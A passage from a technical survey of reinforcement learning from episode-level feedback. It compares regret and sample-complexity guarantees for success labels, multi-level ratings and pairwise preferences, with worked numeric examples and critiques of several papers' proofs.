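Raising the score from 0 to 0.5 increases the probability of success from 50% to 62%, but raising it from 5 to 5.5 increases the probability only from 99.3% to 99.6%. The second change hardly affects the value of that trajectory, but the weight that produced it may matter a great deal for a trajectory whose score is near zero. A learner whose episodes nearly all succeed, or nearly all fail, therefore learns slowly about weights that may matter for other trajectories.

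κ covers every weight vector the assumptions allow, so an overly cautious choice of B makes κ large even if the true scores are moderate. The regret guarantee grows with √κ, and therefore exponentially with B. However, only Du and colleagues prove that an exponential factor is unavoidable, and their proof is for regret measured in score.

### How the algorithm chooses a policy

Before each episode, the learner fits the weights to past labels with regularised logistic regression. It minimises

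−Σ [y log σ(w·φ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·φ))] + ‖w‖²/2,

where the sum runs over past episodes and y is the label. This function is convex, so the minimum is easy to find. Some earlier methods for logistic models also needed a projection step that could be hard to compute.

The learner then works out how wrong the predicted success probability of each trajectory could be. Let Σ_t = κI + Σ φφᵀ, where the sum again runs over past episodes. With high probability, the error is at most

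√κ · β · √(φ(τ)ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ(τ))

for all trajectories and all episodes at once. The factor β is of order d³ + B^(3/2), up to logarithms. If the learner has played only one trajectory, n times, and its features have length 1, the width for that trajectory is β√(κ/(κ + n)). It therefore takes about κ repetitions before the width starts to shrink much.

For the transitions, the learner uses observed frequencies. It gives each state-action pair with n past visits a bonus of min{2, 4√(L/n)}, where L is a logarithm that depends on S, A, H and N. It then looks for the policy that maximises the expected value, under the estimated transitions, of

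min{predicted success probability + width, 1} + the bonuses along the trajectory.

The search covers every policy, including those that use the full history. The learner plays the policy it finds, observes the label and repeats the process.

These widths are too large to be useful at realistic sample sizes. With 11 features, B = 5, 1,000 episodes and a 1% chance of failure, β is about 720,000. Even after 1,000 repetitions of one trajectory, that trajectory's width would be about 260,000. The algorithm would still cap the trajectory's optimistic success probability at 1, so the labels would not have affected which policy it chose.

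### The regret guarantee

Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret after N episodes is at most of order

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))] √N + (H + S)HSA,

up to logarithmic factors. The proof first shows that the optimistic value of the chosen policy is at least the true value of the best policy. The regret in each episode is then at most the gap between the optimistic and true values of the policy the learner played. Part of this gap comes from uncertainty about the weights, and part from uncertainty about the transitions.

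The table gives the value of each term for S = 100, A = 4, H = 10, d = 11 and B = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Term | Where it comes from | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))√N | Unknown weights | 55,000√N |
| H√((H + S)SA)√N | Unknown transitions | 2,100√N |
| H²√N | Chance variation in the bonuses of each episode | 100√N |
| (H + S)HSA | State-action pairs with few visits | 440,000 in total |

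In the first row, d³ + B^(3/2) comes from β. The remaining √d comes from how often a trajectory can differ from everything the learner has tried before. The squared lengths of the played trajectories, measured using Σ_t⁻¹, add up to at most about d log N, so large widths can't keep recurring.

The leading factor H in the second row comes from the bonuses. The success probability never exceeds 1, but the planner can add a bonus of up to 2 at each step, so the quantity it averages over the estimated transitions can be as large as 2H. This row also appears to be too small by a factor of √H, because the last step of the proof counts N visits to state-action pairs in N episodes, but each episode contains about H. Correcting this would raise 2,100 to about 6,600.

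Each episode loses at most 1, so regret over N episodes can't exceed N. In this example, the guarantee improves on that trivial bound only after about 3 billion episodes. With per-step rewards and returns rescaled to [0, 1], the best possible rate is √(SAN), or 20√N here. Most of the gap between the guarantee and this rate comes from the term for the unknown weights.

### Exponentially many histories

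History-dependent policies complicate the part of the proof that replaces the true transition probabilities with estimates. The proof makes this replacement one step at a time. At each step, it averages a function over the next state, once using the true probabilities and once using the observed frequencies, and compares the two results. The function is the expected outcome of the episode given the next state and everything that happened before it.

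Because rewards and policies need not be Markov here, this function can differ between histories that lead to the same state and action. In the coffee example, arriving in the kitchen has different consequences depending on whether anyone asked for coffee. The estimated transitions must therefore be accurate for a separate function after each partial trajectory, and there can be (SA)^(H−1) such functions by the last step.

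A union bound covers many functions at once with only a modest increase in the error bound. For one fixed function and n visits, the error is at most of order √(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. To cover M functions, the proof sets each one's failure probability to δ/M, which keeps the total at most δ and changes log(1/δ) to log M + log(1/δ). With S = 100, A = 4 and H = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ partial trajectories before the last step, but the logarithm of this number is only 54. At δ = 0.01, the error bound becomes about three times as large. In general, the union bound adds H log(SA) under the square root, which accounts for the H in the factor H + S.

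The S in this factor has a different origin. The best policy does not depend on the data, but the learner chooses its policy after seeing the data. The function it needs to average therefore depends on the same visits that produced the estimate, so a bound for a function chosen in advance doesn't apply. Chatterji and colleagues solve this with a grid of (8NH²)^S functions, fine enough that every bounded function of the next state is close to one of them. The logarithm of the number of functions is S log(8NH²), or about 2,050 in the example if N is one million, compared with 54 for partial trajectories.

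The grid also seems to make the count of partial trajectories unnecessary, because it approximates every possible function of the next state, whatever history produced that function. If the estimates are accurate for each grid function at each of the SA state-action pairs, they are accurate for all histories. The factor H + S could then be reduced to S, which would help when episodes have more steps than the environment has states. The extra H comes from this proof and is not evidence that history-dependent policies make transitions harder to learn.

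### What more features do to the guarantee

The wider reward class affects the regret bound much more through d. When d³ is large compared with B^(3/2), the term for unknown weights is about d^3.5 √(κN). The next table gives the d^3.5 factor for the three versions of the ten-step chain, with κ held fixed. The number of episodes needed for a given average regret grows with the square of the regret bound, so the last column is the square of the fourth.

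| What the score may depend on | d | d^3.5 | Regret bound relative to d = 11 | Episodes relative to d = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 11 | 4,400 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps and pairs of steps | 56 | 1.3 million | 300 | 89,000 |
| Anything in the trajectory | 1,024 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 7.8 million | 6 × 10¹³ |

Allowing pairs of steps to interact multiplies the guarantee by about 300. This ratio compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that interactions make learning 300 times harder. A much simpler method has a better guarantee in all three cases. The chain's transitions are deterministic, so each of the 1,024 action sequences has a fixed probability of success. A standard bandit algorithm can treat the sequences as unrelated options, with regret of order √(1,024N), or 32√N. This is far below the 4,400√(κN) for the smallest set of features.

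The feature-based guarantee eventually becomes the smaller of the two, because the number of sequences doubles with each step. With H + 1 features and κ at its minimum of 4, this happens at about H = 40, ignoring constants and logarithms. At shorter horizons, the ratio of 300 mostly reflects how quickly a loose bound grows with d.

### Making the planning feasible

The algorithm has to search over all history-dependent policies before every episode. It could do this by working backwards from the end of every possible history, but with 100 states, four actions and ten steps there are about 10²⁶ histories. Chatterji and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that plans in polynomial time under two more assumptions.

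The features must now be sums over steps, φ(τ) = φ_1(s_1, a_1) + … + φ_H(s_H, a_H), which rules out the pair features in the chain. The score is additive again, so memory is useful only because the logistic function is nonlinear.

The width is still not a sum over steps, for the same reason as the bonus for noisy totals. Chatterji and colleagues replace it with the sum of the widths of the individual steps' features. By the triangle inequality, this sum is never smaller than the original width, so the algorithm remains optimistic. A planner now needs to track only the current state and step and the running score and width. Approximate dynamic programming can then find a policy within ε of the optimistic best in time polynomial in S, A, H, d, B, 1/ε and the length of the fitted weights.

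The summed width can be far too large if the data cover some directions in feature space much better than others. The other assumption, explorability, helps prevent this. It requires that features from different steps be orthogonal and that, for every unit vector v, some policy makes the average of v·φ(τ) at least some constant ω > 0. The ten features of ±1/√10 in the chain satisfy this with ω = 0.32.

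A full table of indicators, with one feature for each combination of state, action and step, does not satisfy this condition, although Chatterji and colleagues use it as an example of a feature map. As with the 20-entry table for the chain, adding a constant to all of one step's weights and subtracting it from all of another's leaves every trajectory's score unchanged, so no policy can explore that direction in weight space. One would have to remove such redundancies first.

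The algorithm first builds a mixture of exploratory policies. It finds the direction v that its data cover least, treats v·φ_h as an ordinary per-step reward, and runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that move far in that direction. It repeats this until it has covered every direction, which takes about d rounds, up to logarithmic factors. After that, it plays the exploratory mixture in episode t with probability 1/t^(1/3), and the optimistic policy otherwise. Over a million episodes, it plays the exploratory mixture about 15,000 times.

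The resulting regret guarantee has a main term of order

√(κH) · (d/ω) · (d³ + B^(3/2)) · N^(2/3).

The transition terms are the same as before, and the initial exploration adds a term that grows only logarithmically with N. After t episodes, exploration guarantees data of order t^(2/3) in the least-covered direction, while the best-covered direction can have at most about t. The ratio between them is of order t^(1/3), and the summed width can exceed the original by a factor of order the square root of that ratio. This multiplies the earlier rate of √N by N^(1/6). The average regret now falls as 1/N^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many episodes instead of four.

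Chatterji and colleagues do not show that efficient planning requires this slower rate. Du and colleagues obtain √N regret with an efficient algorithm, but for the expected score, which doesn't settle whether the same rate is possible for success probabilities. Their algorithm fits per-step rewards to the labels, perturbs those rewards at random as Efroni and colleagues do for totals, and plans backwards from the last step.

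### Ratings with several levels

A person judging a finished job may be able to give a rating as easily as a verdict of success or failure. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the model to M ratings, from 0 to M − 1. Each rating i has its own weight vector w_i, and the person gives that rating with probability

exp(w_i·φ(τ)) / Σ_j exp(w_j·φ(τ)).

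With two ratings, this model reduces to the logistic model with weights w_1 − w_0. A policy's value is its average rating, so returns lie in [0, M − 1]. Elahi and colleagues assume the learner knows the transitions, which removes the need for a transition bonus. The best policy may still depend on history.

Their learner fits all the weights by maximum likelihood and adds a bonus to each predicted rating, with a cap at M − 1. The bonus is the same for every trajectory, so below the cap it doesn't favour trajectories the learner knows little about. Up to logarithms of N, the main term of the regret guarantee is of order

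M · e^(8B) · (log M + 2B) · √N / λ.

Here B/M is the maximum length of each weight vector, and λ measures how well the data cover the directions in which the weights can vary. With two ratings, B limits the scores exactly as in the logistic model, so e^(8B) can be compared directly with √κ. At B = 1, e^(8B) is about 3,000, while √κ is 2.3.

Elahi and colleagues assume that λ is positive, but in the model as written it is zero. Adding the same vector to every w_i leaves every probability unchanged, so no data can reveal the shift. Requiring the weight vectors to sum to zero would fix this problem, but λ is defined as the lowest coverage after any number of episodes, including the first, and one trajectory covers at most one direction in feature space. The theorem therefore also needs initial exploration that the algorithm does not include.

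Even then, the guarantee may not give a √N rate. If the chain has a single best trajectory and the learner plays other trajectories in a fraction p of its N episodes, its regret is at least proportional to pN. But λ is at most proportional to p, because the best trajectory covers only one direction, so the guarantee is at least proportional to √N/p. Since the guarantee must also be at least as large as the regret, it is at least of order N^(3/4), the value at which the two lower bounds balance, when p = 1/N^(1/4).

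Finer ratings should give the learner more information, but the bound doesn't reflect this benefit. Dividing returns by M − 1 to put them in [0, 1] removes the factor of M at the front, but λ shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so the bound still grows with the number of rating levels.

Elahi and colleagues also ran simulations on an 8 × 8 grid, where an agent had 50 steps to collect three coins and reach a goal. They report that, with four or six rating levels, the agent learned an optimal policy within 6,000 episodes, and that learning slowed as they replaced more ratings with random ones. They used a bonus of 10/√n after n episodes, much smaller than the theorem's, and searched only Markov policies. The ratings depended on which coins the agent had collected, which can't be determined from its position alone, so a policy with memory might have done better.

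## Comparisons of two trajectories, with a linear score

A comparison fits into the same logistic regression as a success-or-failure label. If trajectory τ has score w·φ(τ), the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(w·[φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)]).

The learner fits w as before, but uses the difference between the features of two trajectories instead of the features of one. Any feature that the two trajectories share cancels out. In the two-action chain, the learner can't learn about the bonus for step 1 by comparing two action sequences that both start with action 1. The base value always cancels, which leaves 10 unknown weights in the ten-step chain, or 55 if pairs of steps can interact.

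With comparisons, researchers usually look for the policy with the highest average score instead of the highest probability of success, so the policy no longer needs memory if the score is additive.

### The first finite-time guarantees

Novoseller and colleagues (2020) applied Thompson sampling to both the rewards and the transitions, and proved that the learner's regret eventually grows more slowly than the number of time steps. This result is only asymptotic, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that the time before it takes effect could be exponential in the horizon. They also gave the first bounds for a finite amount of data.

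The policy with the highest value may lose most of its comparisons. Suppose policy A earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns nothing, while policy B always earns 0.01. A's value is ten times as high as B's, but an evaluator who makes no mistakes prefers A's trajectory only 10% of the time. With three policies, preferences can form a cycle, so that no policy beats both of the others.

Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the policy with the higher value wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. This holds if the probability of winning is linear in the score difference. They also list the Bradley–Terry model as an example, but it satisfies the assumption only if it is applied to the policies' average scores. If it is applied to individual trajectories, with score differences multiplied by 10, a policy that earns 1 with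 probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise wins 44% of its comparisons with one that always earns 0.05.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in one state at a time. To reach a state, the learner uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there. It then tries one of two actions and follows the policy already chosen for later steps. After doing this for both actions, it requests a comparison of the two continuations. A dueling bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options through noisy comparisons, selects the actions to try. This approach needs an additive reward because it compares actions without considering what happened before the learner reached the state.

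The learner can stop once it has found an action within about ε/H of the best in every state, or it can spend the same number of episodes on every state. The second rule compares actions less accurately in states the learner rarely reaches, but mistakes there have little effect on a policy's value. The bounds below assume values in [0, 1] and omit logarithms.

| Stopping rule | Environment steps | Comparisons |
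|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy in every state | H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε | H²SA/ε² |
| Same number of episodes for every state | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε | HS²A/ε² |

With H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 0.001, the first rule takes about 100 times as many steps as the second but a tenth as many comparisons. At ε = 0.1, the term they share dominates and both take about 4 × 10¹² steps, so the first rule is better because it needs 4 million comparisons instead of 40 million. The second rule therefore saves steps only when ε is below about 1/S. Xu and colleagues also give a lower bound of order SA/ε² comparisons, so the first rule uses at most about H² times as many as necessary.

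### How Dueling RL chooses two policies

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) first estimates the weights and then compares the policies' average scores, which avoids the problem with win rates. The features can describe the whole trajectory, so the score can depend on history. In each of T rounds, the learner plays two policies and sees one comparison. Its regret for the round is the best policy's score minus the average score of the two policies it played.

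Playing the policy that looks best twice would often produce two similar trajectories and reveal little. The learner instead keeps a set of candidate policies and plays the two whose relative merits are least certain. Let φ(π) be the average features of policy π, and let V be a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over past rounds, where x is the difference between the average features of the two policies played. For two policies π and π′, the margin of error is

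γ √([φ(π) − φ(π′)]ᵀ V⁻¹ [φ(π) − φ(π′)]),

where γ sets the confidence level. A policy remains a candidate if no other policy's estimated score exceeds its own by more than this margin. The learner then plays the pair of candidates with the largest margin.

In the three-step chain, for example, suppose the learner knows that b₁ is positive but knows nothing about b₂ and b₃. The candidates are 100, 101, 110 and 111. They all use action 1 at step 1, so the learner makes no more comparisons to learn about b₁. It might first compare 111 with 100, and the result depends on b₂ + b₃. Once it knows that sum accurately, the most uncertain pair is 110 and 101, whose comparison depends on b₂ − b₃. The sum and the difference together determine both bonuses.

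This rule also limits regret. With high probability, the best policy is a candidate in every round. The estimated score of any other candidate is at most one margin below that of the best policy, and this estimated gap is wrong by at most one margin, so the true gap is at most two margins. The learner plays the pair with the largest margin, so its regret in that round is at most twice that margin. The squared margins, divided by γ², add up to about d log T over all rounds, so total regret grows as √T.

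Suppose that features have length at most 1 and weights have length at most B, as in the model of Chatterji and colleagues. When the learner knows the transitions, the regret guarantee is of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors. (A remark after the theorem gives √κ instead, but the theorem's own expression contains κ.) When it doesn't, the guarantee becomes

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)S√(AdT).

The curvature constant κ can be much larger with comparisons than with labels. Scores between −B and B can differ by as much as 2B, so at B = 5 the constant rises from about 150 to 22,000. Pacchiano and colleagues define κ using the features of single trajectories, which gives the smaller number, although their regression uses the difference between two trajectories' features.

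The number of features matters far less here than in the guarantee of Chatterji and colleagues. Letting pairs of steps interact in the ten-step chain raises d from 10 to 55, which multiplies the main term by 5.5 if κ stays the same, compared with about 300 for success-or-failure labels. The two bounds measure regret differently, but they rest on similar regressions, so most of the factor of 300 probably comes from the earlier proof.

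Pacchiano and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d√T for linear bandits rather than proving their own. It implies that no algorithm can improve on d√T for every set of features, but it does not show that the factor κ or the terms for unknown transitions are necessary.

### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Dueling RL asks for a comparison in every round, even though people's answers don't help it learn the transitions. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two tasks. Their learner proceeds as follows:

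1. It explores the environment without any feedback until it can predict the average features of every policy accurately.
2. It selects N pairs of policies, one after another, each time choosing the pair whose difference in features the earlier pairs cover least.
3. It plays each pair once and then asks people to compare all the resulting pairs of trajectories.
4. It fits the weights by maximum likelihood and returns the policy with the highest predicted score.

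The selection in the second step doesn't depend on anyone's answers, so people can make all the comparisons in parallel. The learner can also reuse the same trajectories to learn a different reward, provided it is linear in the same features. But the learner can't rule out bad policies early, so the guarantee covers the final policy but not regret during learning.

Each step's reward is linear in d known features and lies in [0, 1], and the total is at most r_max. With a separate list of weights for each step, the whole trajectory has Hd features. Because the selection rule always picks the least-covered difference, the squared uncertainty about any two policies is at most of order Hd/N after N pairs, up to logarithms. For a policy within ε of the best, Zhan and colleagues need

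N of order κ²B²R⁴H⁵d²/ε²

comparisons, where R and B limit the lengths of each step's features and weights. The number of states does not appear, because people only provide information about the reward.

Zhan and colleagues compare this with the guarantee for Dueling RL, leaving out H, B and R. With either method, the learner must play (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories. Dueling RL needs a comparison of every pair, while the newer method needs only κ²d²/ε² comparisons. The table gives the number of comparisons multiplied by ε² for S = 100 and A = 4.

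| Features per step | Largest score difference | Dueling RL | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 400,000 | 2,600 |
| 400 (a full table of rewards) | 1 | 20 million | 4.1 million |
| 10 | 10 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ |

The saving is largest when a few features describe the reward and scores don't differ much. When scores can differ by 10, learning the weights dominates both bounds, and exploring first saves almost nothing. (The table uses κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max). Zhan and colleagues write 2r_max in both exponents, but two totals between 0 and r_max can't differ by more than r_max.)

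When the transitions are also linear in the features, a second version replaces the number of states with the number of features. It needs about (d⁵L + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories, where L is the logarithm of the covering number of the policy class. It still needs only about κ²d²/ε² comparisons.

### Randomisation for planning and queries

Both methods must find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that the data cover poorly. Wu and Sun (2023) note in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that planning backwards cannot solve this problem and that it is unclear how to solve it efficiently, even with a small table of states. They use random perturbation instead, as Efroni and colleagues and Cassel and colleagues do for totals.

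Their learner adds Gaussian noise to the weights it fitted to past comparisons and to its estimates of future value, then plans backwards. It plays the resulting policy alongside the previous round's policy, so both improve over time, and calculating the regret of one is enough to bound the regret of both.

The learner requests a comparison only when the difference in score between the two trajectories is still too uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, it draws two random sets of weights from its current distribution, computes the difference in score under each set, and takes the gap between the two results. If the average gap over many such draws is above a threshold η, it requests a comparison. Otherwise, it continues without one.

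Wu and Sun assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d features, that each step's reward lies in [0, 1], and that the features of a whole trajectory have length at most 1. With γ now denoting √(κ + B²), where B limits the length of the weights, they guarantee, up to logarithmic factors,

regret of order ηT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

and at most about d⁴γ⁴/η² queries.

A lower threshold reduces regret but requires more queries. If η = 1/T^b for some b between 0 and 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−b) and queries grow as T^(2b). Over a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, b = 1/2 gives regret of 1,000 with a query in every round, while b = 1/4 gives regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 queries. An earlier lower bound for a simpler problem, in which each comparison involves a single action, shows that this tradeoff has the best possible dependence on T.

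The other factors are very large. With d = 10, H = 10, B = 10 and the logistic link, the last term of the regret bound is about 3 × 10²⁰. The two policies together can lose at most 20 per round, so the bound is uninformative for the first 10¹⁹ rounds. The guarantee shows that a single algorithm can combine √T regret, polynomial computation and few queries as T grows, but it doesn't realistically estimate the number of queries.

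Wu and Sun also give an algorithm that draws whole reward and transition models from a Bayesian posterior. It works without changes when the reward depends on history, but they don't know how to plan efficiently in that case.

### How the range of scores affects the cost

All the guarantees for fitted weights depend on κ, which grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in score. The number of comparisons in the bound of Zhan and colleagues grows with κ², which is about 26 when scores differ by at most 1 and about 5 × 10⁸ when they differ by at most 10. Suppose there are ten features and the goal is a policy whose score falls short of the best by at most a tenth of the range. Ignoring its other factors, the bound gives about 260,000 comparisons in the first case and 5 × 10¹⁰ in the second. For comparison, Wu and Sun note that the training data for InstructGPT, a language model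 trained on human preferences, included about 30,000 instances of human feedback.

For success-or-failure labels, the lower bound of Du and colleagues gives the rate of this growth. With each step's reward between −r_max and r_max and one label per episode, regret measured in score must be at least of order

exp((1/2 − c) · H r_max) · √(SAK)

for any constant c between 0 and 1/2, once the number of episodes K is large enough.

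In the proof, the first action determines whether the learner earns r_max at every step or slightly less. Suppose the two trajectories score 10 and 9.9. Both succeed more than 99.99% of the time, and their probabilities of success differ by only about 0.0005 percentage points. Telling them apart takes about 5,000 times as many labels as telling apart scores of 0.05 and −0.05, although choosing the wrong action lowers the score by 0.1 in both cases.

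More frequent labels reduce the exponential factor. If the learner gets a separate label for each of m equal segments of the episode, the factor in the guarantee of Du and colleagues falls to exp(H r_max/(2m)). When H r_max = 10, this is about 148 for one label per episode, 12 for two labels and 2.7 for five. If the learner knows the transitions and sees the noisy total reward of each segment instead of a label, the number of segments does not change how fast its best possible regret grows with H and K. The exponential factor therefore comes from the flat parts of the link function, and infrequent labels increase it because more reward accumulates before each one.

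A comparison can avoid the flat parts of the logistic curve if the learner can choose two trajectories with similar scores. If it compares trajectories with scores of 10 and 9.9 directly, the better one wins 52.5% of the time, just as it would with scores of 0.05 and −0.05. But if it compares each of them with a fixed trajectory whose score is zero, the probabilities of winning are the same as the probabilities of success in the proof.

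*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents SE-POPO, an algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which the feedback compares two responses to the same prompt. Its guarantee avoids exponential dependence on the maximum reward, contrary to an earlier conjecture that such dependence might be unavoidable. This does not conflict with the lower bound of Du and colleagues, because the learner in their model gets an absolute label for each trajectory and so cannot choose a second trajectory to compare it with.

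The result for prompts may not extend to trajectories in a random environment. A learner that chooses two responses knows exactly what people will compare, but two policies with equal average scores can still produce very different trajectories. Even two runs of the same policy might score 0 and 10 by chance, and that difference would fall on a flat part of the link function.

Zhan and colleagues reduce the range differently, by asking people to compare two actions in the same state. Their evaluator judges each action by the expected total reward from taking it and then following the best policy. In the chain where each step adds or subtracts 0.5, whole trajectories can differ by 10, but one wrong action lowers the total reward by only 1. The relevant value of κ² therefore falls from about 5 × 10⁸ to 26. However, the evaluator must judge how well the best policy would continue after each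 action, which can be much harder than comparing two finished trajectories.

### Rewards outside a fixed list of features

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace the list of features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The kernel corresponds to a linear model with possibly infinitely many features. Their learner fits a regularised logistic regression and explores with random perturbations, much like Wu and Sun's. The learner's running time is polynomial in the number of rounds K.

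A bound that grows with the number of features would be useless here, so the guarantee depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues shrink. If the j-th eigenvalue is at most of order 1/j^β, with β > 1, regret is of order

K^(1 − (β − 1)²/(2β(β + 1))),

up to logarithmic factors. Larger values of β correspond to smoother functions, which are easier to learn.

| β | Regret grows as | Increase in rounds needed to halve average regret |
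|---|---|---|
| 2 | K^0.92 | 4,096 times |
| 5 | K^0.73 | 13 times |
| 10 | K^0.63 | 6.6 times |

For Matérn kernels, which are common, β equals 1 + 2ν/D, where ν measures smoothness and D is the total number of state and action dimensions. With ν = 2.5 and D = 5, β is only 2, and regret per round still falls towards zero, but very slowly.

Pavlovic and colleagues assume that each step's reward lies in [0, 1] and that evaluators compare the total rewards of the two trajectories. The kernel can therefore represent complicated rewards for individual steps, but not a bonus for picking something up at step 3 and delivering it at step 7, unless the state records the pickup.

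## Comparisons under a general class of trajectory scores

The linear guarantees grow with d, the number of features. If the learner knows only that the true score belongs to a wider class of functions, there may be no list of features to count. Theorists then replace d with the covering number and the eluder dimension of the class.

### Two ways to measure a class

The ε-covering number of a class of functions is the smallest number of its members such that every member is within ε of one of them at every input. For a finite class, this is at most the number of members. For a linear class with d features and bounded weights, it is about (1/ε)^d, because rounding each weight to one of about 1/ε values gives a cover, so its logarithm is about d log(1/ε). Regret bounds contain the logarithm because a union bound over N candidate functions contributes only log N.

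Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, use the eluder dimension to bound regret. Its definition starts from a notion of independence. An input x is α-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f and g with

√(Σ (f(x_i) − g(x_i))²) ≤ α and |f(x) − g(x)| > α.

In other words, f and g nearly agree on everything the learner has tried, but they disagree at x. The eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some α′ ≥ α, every input is α′-independent of the ones before it. A repeated input is never independent, so the eluder dimension can't exceed the number of distinct inputs. For a linear class it is about d, up to a logarithm. (Some papers write ≥ in place of >, which can at most double the two counts in the next example.)

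### A secret trajectory and a parity rule

Two classes of rewards on the ten-step chain show how much the measures can differ. In the first class, one secret trajectory has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. In the second, a trajectory has reward 1 if it takes action 1 at an odd number of steps in a secret subset of the ten, and 0 otherwise. Both classes have 1,024 members, because there are 1,024 trajectories and 1,024 subsets. For any α below 1, the eluder dimension is 1,023 for the first class and 10 for the second.

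Two members of the secret-trajectory class, with secret trajectories a and b, differ only at a and b. If all the trajectories are listed in any order, each of the first 1,023 is independent of its predecessors, because when a is that trajectory and b is the last one on the list, the two rewards agree on everything before a and differ at a. No sequence can be longer, because any two members differ by 1 on at least one of any 1,023 distinct trajectories.

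In the parity class, each trajectory is a string of ten bits, and we add strings bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. If two subsets give equal rewards on each of two strings, they also give equal rewards on the sum of those strings. A new string can therefore be independent only if it isn't a sum of earlier ones. Each independent string doubles the number of possible sums, and there are only 2^10 strings, so a sequence has at most ten independent strings. The ten strings with a single 1 reach this limit, because the subset containing only step h and the empty subset differ on the string with its 1 at step h but agree on the other nine.

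The counts correspond to a real difference in difficulty. Without noise, a learner that tries trajectories one by one needs about 512 episodes on average to find the secret one, because each failure rules out only one candidate, while ten episodes are enough to identify the parity subset. The number of functions in a class therefore doesn't determine how much exploration it requires.

Even the eluder dimension can overstate how much data a learner needs. Unless the parity subset is empty, half of all trajectories score 1, so a learner that only has to find one of them needs two random attempts on average.

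### Comparisons without a list of features

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses both measures to bound regret from comparisons. In each of K rounds, the learner plays two policies, which may depend on history, and sees one noisy comparison of the two resulting trajectories. The learner is given a class of functions f(τ₁, τ₂) that contains the true probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₂. Any class of trajectory scores r gives such a class through a link function σ, with f(τ₁, τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)). The theorem also covers preferences that fit no score, since it requires only that f lies in [0, 1] and that f(τ₁, τ₂) + f(τ₂, τ₁) = 1.

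Chen, Zhong and colleagues assume that some policy π* wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy always exists, because π* may choose its actions at random. A policy's regret is the probability that π* beats it, minus 1/2. The regret for a round is the sum over the two policies played, so it is at most 1.

This goal differs from finding the policy with the highest average score. Under this goal, the policy that always earns 0.01 in the earlier example is better than the one that usually earns nothing, even though its value is a tenth as large.

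The transition probabilities also belong to a known class. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measure its complexity using functions that take a state s, an action a and a function V of the next state, and return the average of V at the next state. In a linear mixture model, which is a simple case, the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a is a weighted sum of known features of (s, a, s′).

Before each round, the learner updates its estimates and chooses two policies as follows:

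1. It fits the preference function to past verdicts by least squares, counting a win for the first trajectory as 1 and a loss as 0.
2. It keeps every function in the class whose squared distance from the fit, summed over past pairs, is at most β = 8 log(2KN/δ). Here N is the covering number at scale 1/K and δ is the allowed probability of failure.
3. It gives each pair of trajectories a bonus equal to the largest difference between two of the remaining functions.
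4. It builds a similar set for the transitions, gives each state and action a bonus, and adds these bonuses along each trajectory.
5. It keeps as candidates the policies whose estimated chance of winning, plus the bonuses, is at least 1/2 against every other policy.
6. It plays the two candidates with the largest expected total bonus.

The last two steps follow Dueling RL, with the width of a general set of functions in place of a margin calculated from features.

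The learner fits the transitions by predicting V at the next state, so it must choose V. Ordinary algorithms use their current estimate of future value, but here the feedback depends on the whole trajectory, so no such estimate exists for a single state. Chen, Zhong and colleagues choose the V on which the remaining transition models disagree most at the current state and action. The resulting bonus covers every possible V, whatever history produced it. Their proof therefore doesn't need to count partial trajectories, unlike that of Chatterji and colleagues.

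### The regret bound and its terms

With high probability, regret after K rounds is at most of order

√(d_trans · H · K · log N_trans) + √(d_pref · K · log N_pref),

up to logarithmic factors.

| Symbol | What it measures | Size of the linear version, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| d_pref | Eluder dimension of the preference class, over pairs of trajectories | Number of preference features |
| log N_pref | Logarithm of the preference class's covering number | Number of preference features |
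| d_trans | Eluder dimension of the transition class, over states, actions and functions of the next state | Number of transition features |
| log N_trans | Logarithm of the transition class's covering number | Number of transition features |

The bound depends on the number of states only if the transition class does. A full table of transition probabilities has S²A entries, so the transition term becomes about S²A√(HK). With S = 100, A = 4 and H = 10, this term is about 126,000√K, which is below the trivial bound of K only after about 16 billion rounds.

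One step of the proof has a gap. It averages the bonuses over trajectories simulated with the estimated transitions, then treats this average as if it came from trajectories the learner had played. Capping each trajectory's transition bonus at 1 and comparing the true and estimated transitions once more should close the gap with the loss of a constant factor.

### Why regret grows as a square root

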